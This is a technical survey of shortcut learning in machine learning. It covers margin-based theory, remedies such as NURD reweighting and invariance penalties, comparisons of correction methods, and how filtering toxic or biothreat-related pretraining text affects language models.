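Here y is the label, 1 or −1, and the input contains it as a perfect signal. The nuisance n equals y in 90% of training inputs and −y in the rest. B is 10, so the shortcut is ten times as large as the signal. The other 298 numbers, δ, are random noise. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model, f(x) = w·x, on 1,000 inputs. It classified every training input correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% when they tested it on inputs where n equalled y only 10% of the time.

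Their explanation depends on the margin, m = y·f(x), which is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. The cross-entropy loss for one input is

log(1 + e^(−m))

This loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the margins. Earlier research had shown that if a linear model can classify all the training inputs correctly, its weights approach the direction of the max-margin solution. That solution has the smallest sum of squared weights for which every margin is at least 1.

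A simplified version shows why small weights favour the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut is wrong for only 10 of the 1,000 training inputs. Instead of noise, each of these 10 exceptions has its own feature, with a strength of √300 (about 17.3) in that input and zero in all others. The table compares four ways to set the weights.

| Features used | Sum of squared weights | Margin, ordinary inputs | Margin, the 10 exceptions | Margin, new exceptions |
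|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 0.01 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Shortcut and private features | 0.143 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Best mixture of all three | 0.125 | 1 | 1 | −0.75 |

The signal needs a weight of 1 to produce a margin of 1, but the shortcut is ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1. The private features then correct the exceptions for a penalty of about 0.013 each. In the best mixture, the shortcut contributes about 0.87 to the margin of an ordinary input and the signal only 0.13. The model misclassifies a new exception because it has none of the private features that the model memorised.

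In the original task, every input contains noise, so weights that correct the exceptions also disturb the other inputs. With d numbers in each input, the correction grows in proportion to d and the disturbance only to √d. Puli and colleagues proved that the shortcut outweighs the signal, with high probability, under the following conditions on the number of training inputs n and the number of exceptions k:

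- n is above some constant, and k is less than n/10.
- d is at least C₁ k log(3n), so there is enough noise to memorise the exceptions.
- B is greater than C₂ √(d/k), so the shortcut is large enough.

C₁ and C₂ are constants. The result can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training inputs. But if the share of exceptions and d stay fixed, k grows with the dataset and the second condition eventually fails. With unlimited data, memorising noise no longer works, and the model has to give the signal more weight than the shortcut.

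A linear model works directly on its input, so the signal is fully available to it. Its errors come entirely from how it weights the features.

The same analysis suggests a remedy, which is to make all the margins equal. Puli and colleagues proved that if their task has more training inputs than weights, only a model that uses the signal alone can do this. (The private features in the simplified example are an exception, because they don't disturb the other inputs.) One way to encourage equal margins is to add a penalty to the loss:

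L = log(1 + e^(−m)) + λ f(x)²

The penalty discourages the large margins that a shortcut gives to ordinary inputs. The table shows worst-group accuracy on three standard datasets, averaged over two runs. The researchers chose the training settings for these results without using nuisance labels.

| Loss | Waterbirds | Hair colour of celebrities | Toxic online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
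| With the penalty | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |

The shortcut is gender in the second dataset and the mention of a demographic group in the third. The improvement supports the idea that the loss itself contributes to reliance on shortcuts. It doesn't show whether the penalty improved the representation or only the output layer's weights, since both changed during training.

### Learning the easier feature first

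A linear model can only weight features that are already in its input, but a network also has to compute some of its features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a task in which the signal takes more computation than the shortcut. Each input is a list of d values, each either 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, which is an XOR. The third value is a shortcut that equals the label except in a fraction λ of inputs. The remaining values are random.

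Both layers of a two-layer ReLU network were trained by stochastic gradient descent, using new inputs at every step. Unlike the linear model, the network therefore couldn't gain anything by memorising exceptions. The proof requires small initial weights, large batches, enough neurons and an almost perfect shortcut, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log(d) as d grows.

They proved that under these conditions the network learns the shortcut and still hasn't learned the XOR after about as many steps as it would need without the shortcut. Its accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where the shortcut is right and 0% on the others.

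The third value, the shortcut, is strongly correlated with the label on its own, so the gradient increases its weight from the first step. Neither of the first two values is individually correlated with the label, because only their combination matters. The shortcut's weights soon grow exponentially and dominate every neuron.

This growth then suppresses the signal in two ways. First, an input's effect on the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin. This factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.007 at a margin of 5, so inputs that the shortcut classifies correctly soon have almost no effect. Second, a ReLU neuron can help compute the XOR only if the first two values affect whether it is active. Once the shortcut's weight is large, the third value alone determines whether the neuron is active.

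This result comes closer to blindness than the linear result, because the hidden layer never learns to compute the signal. However, the proof doesn't show that information about the first two values is missing. In similar experiments by Hermann and Lampinen, probes could read individual input bits but not the feature that depended on several of them.

If the shortcut has a fixed share of exceptions, the signal may win later. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a simplified model of one neuron in which the shortcut stops growing when the margin on ordinary inputs reaches log((1 − λ)/λ). At that point, the exceptions push its weight down as strongly as the ordinary inputs push it up. The signal then grows exponentially at the rate

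R = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

R is about 0.40 when 10% of inputs are exceptions, 0.09 at 1%, and 0.014 at 0.1%. The signal still grows when exceptions are rare, but training may end before it overtakes the shortcut. In simulations of the full network with enough exceptions, several neurons began to learn the XOR after about 500 steps, while others continued to represent the shortcut.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, reach a different conclusion about stochastic gradient descent. In their model, training on the whole dataset at every step favours the shortcut, while using small random batches favours the signal. They assume that separate parts of the network have already begun to represent each feature, whereas in the XOR proof the network must learn the signal from scratch and has very few exceptions to learn from.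 In their experiment with coloured digits, the network learned the colour quickly and the digit later. Smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour, and adding random noise to the images increased it.

### Segmentation, text and regression

Most research on shortcuts concerns networks that assign one label to a whole picture. In segmentation, a network labels every pixel, so it can find an object and still name it wrongly. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) adapted Waterbirds to this task in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*. They trained one set of networks on data in which the background was unrelated to the type of bird, and another on data in which it matched the bird 95% of the time. All the test data had equal numbers of each combination of bird type and background. The table shows how a network based on ResNet-50 labeled the pixels that belonged to birds.

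| Result for bird pixels | Background unrelated to the bird | Background matches 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct type of bird | 91.6% | 83.4% |
| Wrong type of bird | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Labelled as background | 2.6% | 4.0% |

The stronger correlation mainly caused the network to confuse one type of bird with the other. The network still found most of the birds. If it had chosen the type from the background alone, it would have been wrong for about half of the bird pixels, because half of the test pictures had the other background. It was wrong for 12.6%, so it relied partly on the background but was clearly not blind to the type of bird.

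Researchers can test whether a text classifier relies on a shortcut by editing its input. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied classifiers trained on the same task as in SNLI, judging how two sentences are related. In the training data, the word "never" often appears in contradictions. A language model rewrites the text to remove such a pattern while preserving the relationship between the sentences, and a second language model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated answer falls significantly, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier used the pattern.

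The edits confirmed 9 of 10 candidate patterns for the language model BERT but only 6 for RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same sentence pairs. They confirmed none on film reviews, where the task was to recognise positive and negative opinions. A correlation in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. The edits measure reliance directly, but they don't test whether the classifiers also represent the meaning that should determine the answer.

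In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied regression, where a network predicts a number. They trained one network to predict the angle of a rotated digit and another to classify digits, with background colour as the shortcut in both tasks. Each colour usually appeared with a particular range of angles or group of digits. When the colour was misleading, the classifier failed on nearly all the affected digits. The regression network's error instead grew smoothly as the angle moved away from the colour's usual range.

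The error could increase smoothly even if the network ignored the digit's angle. If a network always predicted 30 degrees for a red background, its error would be 10 degrees for a digit at 40 degrees and 60 degrees for a digit at 90 degrees. In another of their experiments with coloured digits, errors stayed low for some combinations of colour and angle that were rare in training. This is better evidence that the network could still use the angle in those cases.

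### Classifiers that model the inputs

The classifiers described so far are discriminative, which means that they learn the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x). A generative classifier learns how likely the input is for each label, p(x|y), and chooses the label that maximises

p(x|y) · p(y)

A model has to represent both the bird and the background to assign a high probability to pictures of water birds, so the shortcut alone isn't enough.

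Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from modern generative models. To classify a picture, they added noise to it, had a diffusion model remove the noise once for each possible label, and chose the label that gave the smallest error. For text, they put each possible label at the start and chose the one that made the text most probable. They trained all the models from scratch and chose the settings without using information about the shortcut.

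The table compares ordinary discriminative training with the generative method. "Familiar" means test data like the training data. "Shifted" means test data from the worst group, a new source, or both.

| Dataset | Familiar, ordinary | Familiar, generative | Shifted, ordinary | Shifted, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour of celebrities | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
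| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite pictures | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Toxic online comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did better on shifted data in every case. On celebrity photographs, it gained hardly more than an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of each class, which reached 68.9%. On the online comments, it lost more than 10 percentage points on familiar data.

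Model size doesn't seem to explain the results. The diffusion model was much larger than the ordinary image networks, but larger versions of those networks did no better on Waterbirds. On the comments, the generative model was the smaller of the two.

Measurements during training support another explanation. In the discriminative text classifier, the gradient from comments that fit the shortcut quickly fell almost to zero, as in the XOR analysis. This didn't happen in the generative classifier, because a generative model can always make a text somewhat more probable.

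Having to represent the whole input did not by itself improve worst-group accuracy. In one test, Li, Kumar and Pathak put the label at the end of each comment, so the model learned to predict the text before the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, about the same as the 35.7% of a model that learned to predict only the label. With the label at the start, worst-group accuracy was 61.4%. The researchers didn't probe the representations, but the comparison suggests that a model can learn a lot about its input and still rely on a shortcut when it chooses a label.

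They also compared the two approaches on a task similar to the one that Puli and colleagues used, except that the signal varies slightly around 1 or −1. The generative method was linear discriminant analysis, which describes each class by its average and a shared measure of spread. If the features vary independently within each class, it weights each one by

(difference between the class averages) / (variance within a class)

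The shortcut is B or −B and matches the label 90% of the time. Its class averages differ by 1.6B and its variance is 0.36B², so its weight, the difference divided by the variance, is about 4.4/B. Its contribution is this weight times its size, B, which is 4.4 however large the shortcut is. The signal's class averages differ by 2. If its standard deviation is 0.15, it contributes about 89, or 20 times as much as the shortcut. A large shortcut has an advantage in a max-margin classifier because it needs only a small weight, but it therefore has no such advantage here.

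The method works less well if the signal is noisy. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the signal contributes only about 5.6, so the classifier relies on both features. In the experiments, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one in this case, on both familiar and shifted data. Generative classifiers are also slow because they must evaluate the input separately for every possible label, and a diffusion model needs many evaluations per label. Li, Kumar and Pathak say that using them currently takes too much computation to be practical.

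## Does making the nuisance independent of the label bring the signal back?

The label blindness theorem is compatible with a standard remedy for shortcuts, though the two seem to conflict. Both rest on the fact that an ideal encoder discards anything independent of its training task. Under the theorem, the encoder loses the target label if that label is independent of the task. The remedy instead makes a nuisance independent of the label, so a classifier trained to predict the label has to use the signal.

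| Situation | Training task | Independent of the task | What an ideal encoder loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label blindness | Name the person | Expression (the target label) | Expression |
| Bird classifier, balanced backgrounds | Name the type of bird | Background (a nuisance) | Background |

The bird classifier is trained on the target label itself, so a sufficient representation has to keep the signal. With x1 as the bird and x2 as the background, Theorem 3.1 gives I(n;z) = 0. In the ideal case, then, making the nuisance independent of the label ensures that the classifier's representation contains no information about the nuisance.

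Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, came close to this in a real network. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5, and added a strip of red or blue noise to each picture. When the colour usually matched the answer in training, a probe of the last hidden layer scored 0.996 at identifying the colour, where 0.5 is chance. When the colour was unrelated to the answer, the probe scored 0.486, and accuracy on test pictures without the correlation rose from 71.7% to 88.0%. The effect was weaker for a more complex nuisance, gender in photographs of celebrities. Balancing the data for a network that recognised blond hair lowered the probe's score only from 0.868 to 0.709.

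### Weighting the examples

Developers who can't collect balanced data can weight the data they have. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method called nuisance-randomised distillation (NURD). Its first step gives each training example the weight

w = p(y) / p(y|n)

Examples whose label the nuisance predicts well get small weights, and exceptions get large ones.

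In the earlier example, where a classifier predicts the smile and the person is the nuisance, the filter kept every matching photograph and a fraction q of the mismatched ones. At q = 0.05, 95.2% of the photographs match. A matching photograph therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.952 = 0.525, and a mismatched one gets 0.5/0.0476 = 10.5. With 1,000 matching photographs and 50 mismatched ones, each group has a total weight of 525, so the person no longer predicts the smile.

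The drawback is that a few photographs now have large weights. A common measure of the resulting loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which here is 4q/(1 + q)² times the actual sample size.

| q | Weight if matching | Weight if mismatched | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 0.525 | 10.5 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 50.5 | 4% |
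| 0 | 0.5 | none exists | no balanced sample |

At q = 0.05, the 1,050 weighted photographs give estimates about as precise as 190 balanced ones would. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) likewise warn in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* that weighting alone gives high-variance results. A large network may also memorise the exceptions whatever their weight, as the linear model with private features did.

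At q = 0, the method fails completely. Every photograph in the data has p(y|n) = 1, so all get the same weight and the correlation is unchanged. The missing photographs would need infinite weight, but the data contain none of them. Puli and colleagues therefore assume that every value of the nuisance occurs with every label. The Spanish X-rays, in which the source completely determined the diagnosis, violate this assumption.

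A nuisance such as the border of a picture has too many values to count, so a separate model has to estimate p(y|n). If that model memorises the training labels, it gives each one a probability of 1, so all the weights for a label are again equal. Puli and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data into parts and computing the weights for each part with a model trained on the others.

### When balanced data are not enough

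After weighting, the nuisance alone no longer predicts the label, but a feature may still mix nuisance and signal. Suppose the input consists of two numbers, y − n with a lot of noise and y + n with very little. Their sum does not depend on n. But a model trained on balanced data relies mostly on the second number, because it is less noisy, so its predictions still vary with n. If n later tends to have the opposite sign to y, the two partly cancel in the second number and the model does badly.

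NURD's second step, distillation, therefore looks for a representation z that maximises

I(y;z) − λ I([y,z];n)

Both terms refer to the weighted data. The penalty is zero only if the label and the representation together give no information about the nuisance. Requiring z alone to be independent of n would be too weak. If y and n are independent fair bits, z = y XOR n is independent of n, but z and n together determine y.

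Puli and colleagues proved that a predictor built on a representation with zero penalty does at least as well as one that ignores the input, no matter how the link between nuisance and label changes. The guarantee assumes that everything else stays the same, including how common each label is. In a simulation with mixed features, ordinary training gave 39% accuracy after the link reversed, and NURD gave 58%. The best linear representation without the nuisance would have given 62%.

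They also tested NURD on three kinds of pictures. The nuisance agreed with the label in 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary, familiar data | Ordinary, reversed link | NURD, familiar data | NURD, reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 90% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Water or land bird | 91% | 66% | 85% | 83% |
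| Pneumonia on X-rays | 89% | 37% | 75% | 61% |

On the digits, no model can exceed 75% accuracy without using the colour, because a quarter of the labels don't match the digit. On the birds, a network trained on balanced pictures reached 90%. The X-rays came from two collections, and NURD used the border of each image, outside the lungs, as a stand-in for all the differences between them. Puli and colleagues consider the X-ray accuracy too low for clinical use.

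These scores show that NURD reduced reliance on the nuisance, but not that the ordinary networks were blind to the signal.

### Detecting new objects on familiar backgrounds

Reliance on a nuisance also makes new classes harder to detect. If a classifier has learned to associate water with water birds, it may confidently label a boat on a lake as a water bird, and a detector that relies on low confidence will fail to flag the picture as a new class. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) found that detection became much worse as the correlation between nuisance and label in the training data grew.

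Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the scores of distance-based detectors depend less on the strength of the correlation, but that the representation still contains the background, which makes the boat look more like a water bird. They recommend weighting the training data for detectors that use the classifier's outputs. For distance-based detectors, they add the joint independence penalty.

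On Waterbirds, with the background matching the bird in 70% of training pictures, weighting raised the AUROC for detecting landscapes without a bird from 82.1% to 86.9%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for each figure. Using the border of the picture instead of the recorded background worked about as well. In earlier experiments by Ming, Yin and Li, five methods designed to help classifiers cope with new settings scored between 81.1% and 82.9%, hardly better than ordinary training.

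The penalty helped distance-based detectors in most tests, but not on coloured digits. Results on celebrity photographs with a 90% correlation varied too much to tell whether it helped. The penalty also left some information about the nuisance in the representation.

Zhang and Ranganath found little sign that blindness to backgrounds made it harder to flag pictures from another domain, even though the domain filter described earlier relies on background features. Detection of street numbers and digits in a new colour was generally as good as before or better.

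The penalty has to use the weighted data. In the unweighted photographs at q = 0.05, the smile shares 0.72 bits with the person, so an encoder that outputs the smile is not independent of the person. An encoder whose output depends only on the smile can be independent of the person only if it is also independent of the smile. Applying the penalty to the unweighted data would therefore cause strict blindness to the signal.

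### Does the label cause the features?

Another way to avoid this problem is to require independence separately for each value of the label. Among smiling photographs, an encoder that outputs the smile always gives the same answer, so it passes the test without any weighting. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, showed that whether this is the right requirement depends on how the data arose. They wanted a predictor f whose answer would stay the same if someone changed only the nuisance. Such a predictor has to satisfy one of these conditions:

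| How the data arose | Condition |
|---|---|
| The label causes the features | f independent of n, given y |
| The features cause the label, and a common cause links n and y | f independent of n |
| The features cause the label, and a filter links n and y | f independent of n, given y |

The last row also requires that the nuisance has no real bearing on the label.

In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like SNLI, annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label caused the text. When people vote on whether a product review is helpful, the text causes the label, because they read the review before they vote. Suppose book reviews tend to be positive and also get more helpful votes, whatever their quality. Quality and positive tone may be independent overall, but Berkson's paradox makes them dependent among the helpful reviews, where a badly written review is probably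 about a book and therefore positive. A penalty that required predictions to be independent of tone given the label would therefore discourage the predictor from using quality.

The wrong penalty can do harm in practice. Veitch and colleagues trained the language model BERT to tell whether a review was about clothing, with positive or negative tone as the nuisance. In this task, the product causes the text. Penalising overall dependence on tone made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. On MNLI, where negation words are the nuisance, penalising dependence given the label greatly improved worst-group accuracy, while penalising overall dependence did not improve it.

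Weighting has the same limitation, because it amounts to a filter on both label and nuisance. When the features cause the label, this filter can create a new link between the signal and the nuisance. Schrouff and colleagues observed the resulting loss of accuracy in predicting helpfulness votes on reviews, after adding artificial markers to the text as a nuisance. Tested on data like its own training set, a model trained on equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful reviews reached 65.8% accuracy, while one trained with the markers balanced as well reached 57.4%. On test data without the correlation, balancing the markers raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9%, so it did reduce reliance on them. For tasks where the features cause the label, they recommend using the overall penalty on the unbalanced data, and found that the penalty worked less well after balancing.

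### Nuisances that nobody recorded

All these methods require knowing what the nuisance is. Schrouff and colleagues balanced the colour in their digit pictures but left a second nuisance, a green cross, correlated with the label. Worst-group accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 83.6% when colour was the only nuisance. Adding a penalty for the colour made the result worse, probably because the network then relied entirely on the cross.

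Developers can sometimes find a stand-in for a nuisance that nobody recorded. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, corrupt the inputs to destroy the signal, for example by shuffling a picture's pixels. A model trained on the corrupted inputs can estimate p(y|n). *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) looks for hidden groups in the data. On skin photographs, its method did slightly better than Group DRO, which uses recorded groups and gives more weight to those with a high loss. On one set of digit pictures, it did worse than methods that use group labels for validation.

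Even when the nuisance is known, removing it can remove some of the signal. A bear's fur colour helps identify its species but also depends on habitat, the nuisance here. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor ignores every feature that the nuisance affects, even one that would help in every setting. The predictor also discards too much if the signal and the nuisance have a common cause.

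### How the methods compare

Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five correction methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained a small ResNet from scratch on each of nine datasets. Eight had only 800 training pictures, with 8 in each rare group. In the symmetric versions, the nuisance matched the label 98% of the time, so NURD would give each exception a weight of 25. The study did not include NURD, but it tested two other methods that rebalance groups, Group DRO and deep feature reweighting, which retrains the output layer on balanced examples.

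Two of the other methods find the direction in the representation that corresponds to the nuisance. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the classifier for responding to it. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to alter each picture until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.

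The table shows percentage accuracy on six of the nine datasets, averaged with equal weight over the four combinations of label and nuisance. The methods that need group labels received the correct ones.

| Task | Uncorrected | New output layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smile, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
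| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer in tissue, one rare group | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine datasets, but its teacher gave it information that the other methods lacked. The teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. On the tissue pictures with one rare group, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

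In the squares task, the network had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the nuisance was the brightness of the background. The uncorrected network seemed to ignore the square altogether. But CFKD retrained only the output layer and reached 94.5%, so the frozen representation must already have contained the square's brightness. Deep feature reweighting used the same representation and reached only 52.1%, perhaps because it had just 32 balanced pictures to learn from. So if a new output layer fails to repair a network, that is weak evidence that the signal is missing from the representation.

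Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of the regions that influenced each answer, but the results were too poor to use on four of the nine datasets. Choosing settings was also unreliable because most validation sets had only two pictures from each rare group.

Deep feature reweighting and Group DRO need examples from every group. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC can work with one empty group, because they need only one class that has pictures both with and without the nuisance. If both rare groups are empty, as at q = 0, only CFKD of the five methods can still work, because its generator creates the missing combinations and its teacher labels them. Its developers had earlier shown that it could reduce bias in this case.

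## What does a language model lose when its training text is filtered by label?

The methods in the previous section try to remove a nuisance and keep the signal, whereas developers of language models often filter training text to stop the model from learning certain content. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Many developers first run a keyword list or a classifier over the collection and discard what it flags. For instance, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automatic filters for sexual content and personal data.

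A filter could make a model lose a concept, so that it can no longer tell toxic text from civil text. It could make the model lose facts, so that it recognises a medical question but doesn't know the answer. Or it could change only the model's behaviour, so that it recognises insults as well as before but writes fewer of them. The model's output may look similar in all three cases.

Label blindness covers the loss of a concept but not a missing fact, because labels such as "toxic" and "medical" describe the input. Suppose a model is given the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and its representation keeps every word. The question determines the answer, so the representation has as much mutual information with "Canberra" as possible. A reader who knows geography could work out the answer from the representation, but the model can't because it never stored the fact in its weights.

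### Next-word prediction rewards knowing the label

The label blindness theorem requires the label to be independent of the training task. Next-word prediction doesn't meet this condition, because toxic text continues differently from other text. Suppose 1% of a collection is toxic, and a certain insult has a 20% chance of being the next word in toxic text and a 0.1% chance elsewhere. Knowing whether the text is toxic provides about 0.011 bits of information about whether the insult comes next. If a filter removes 98% of the toxic text and nothing else, this falls to about 0.00026 bits. An ideal encoder would still keep the label, but a real network gets a much weaker training signal for learning it.

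Even a filter that removed all toxic text, and so made the label constant, would leave related text behind. A model still has to represent anger, contempt and the groups that people insult to predict novels and news reports, and it could use these representations to recognise much toxic text.

Image generators seem to combine what they have learned in a similar way. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that generators produced some unsafe pictures even when their training data contained no pictures that a safety filter had flagged. Training only on pictures that four judges all considered safe didn't solve the problem, and with real images the unsafe rate was 23.1%. The paper attributes this to the model's ability to compose unsafe content from safe pictures.

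### Removing toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested toxicity filters on the pretraining data of language models with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored each document with Perspective API, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, and removed those above a threshold. After pretraining, they measured how often each model wrote toxic text. They also fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text and tested it on several datasets, including ToxiGen and DynaHate, which contains deliberately difficult examples.

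The table shows results for C4, a collection of web pages. Higher scores mean better identification in the ToxiGen and DynaHate columns, and more toxic output in the last two.

| Documents removed | Text kept | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 4 | Output after toxic prompts | Output after other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92.2% | 91.4 | 85.7 | 87.8 | 49.6 |
| None | 100% | 91.1 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 41.8 |
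| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 82.8 | 71.3 | 34.8 |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | 90.5 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 30.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | 90.2 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 19.8 |

On average across all the tests, the strictest filter reduced the model's toxic output by 52.1% but its scores for identifying toxic text by only 5.2%. Most of the drop in identification scores was on DynaHate.

The smaller amount of text may explain part of this loss, since the strictest filter also lowered scores on question answering by an average of 2.7%. But it probably doesn't explain all of it, because removing the least toxic 8% of documents improved identification, and so did a filter for writing quality that discarded more than half of the collection.

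Fine-tuning on labelled examples could have taught the concept to a model that lacked it, so the high scores don't rule out blindness after pretraining. Testing for that blindness requires a probe on the frozen pretrained model.

### Adding toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used probes in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a constant amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. 4chan's share of the training text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and the total training text ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained two models for each mixture.

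Their probes were linear classifiers trained to distinguish toxic from harmless text in ToxiGen. They fitted a separate probe to each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, which are components that combine information from different words. The average probe was slightly more accurate in the model trained with 25% forum text than in the one trained with none. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. The model trained with forum text also had more heads with especially accurate probes.

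The toxic text made the concept a little easier to read, but the difference is far too small to suggest that the model trained without it was blind to the concept. C4 is not perfectly clean, and forum posts differ from web pages in slang and style as well as toxicity, so the improvement may not be due to toxicity alone.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model with little data about a concept represents it along a direction that overlaps with those of other concepts. They measure this overlap, which they call entanglement, as

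E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others. If a network has more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. The small test network has 12 features in 4 dimensions, so at least one pair must have an overlap of 0.43 or more. Giving the network more examples of its rarest features sharply reduced their entanglement, bringing it closer to the average of the other features.

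Less overlap should make a concept easier to suppress without damaging the rest of the model. To test this, the researchers used steering, which shifts the activity of selected heads away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. The table shows the output's toxicity, from 0 to 100, after prompts from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings. The last column shows the prediction loss on ordinary web text (lower is better).

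| Training text and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% forum text, none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% forum text, weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| C4 only, strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% forum text, medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% forum text, strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

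The model trained with forum text was more toxic than the one trained without it when neither was steered, but less toxic under weak steering, at nearly the same loss. Under heavier steering, which model did better depended on the test. At a loss of about 2.85, the model trained with forum text did much better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts.

Steering worked best when forum text made up 10% of the training data. Further training on preferred and rejected answers also worked better with forum text, reducing the ToxiGen score to 27.45 with a 10% share and 38.86 with none. Forum text helped fine-tuning on good examples much less, with scores of 37.62 at a 10% share and 39.27 with none. General ability barely changed with the share of forum text.

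The untreated C4 model also shows that a model can write toxic text after training on very little of it. Filtering toxic text therefore seems mainly to change how often a model produces it, and may make the concept of toxicity somewhat harder to read and control.

### Removing facts about biological threats

Filtering has a clearer effect on specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public question set used as a relatively harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

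The simplest filter discarded any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version discarded these documents only if a classifier also labeled them relevant, so it kept more ordinary biology.

The test itself allowed a shortcut, because always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 25% for guessing. The group therefore removed the questions that three other models could all answer from the choices alone. A second test presented each choice to the model separately and took the one it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer.

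| Filter | Threat questions, choices shown | Threat questions, choices hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Keywords only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Keywords, with the classifier in the final stage | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |

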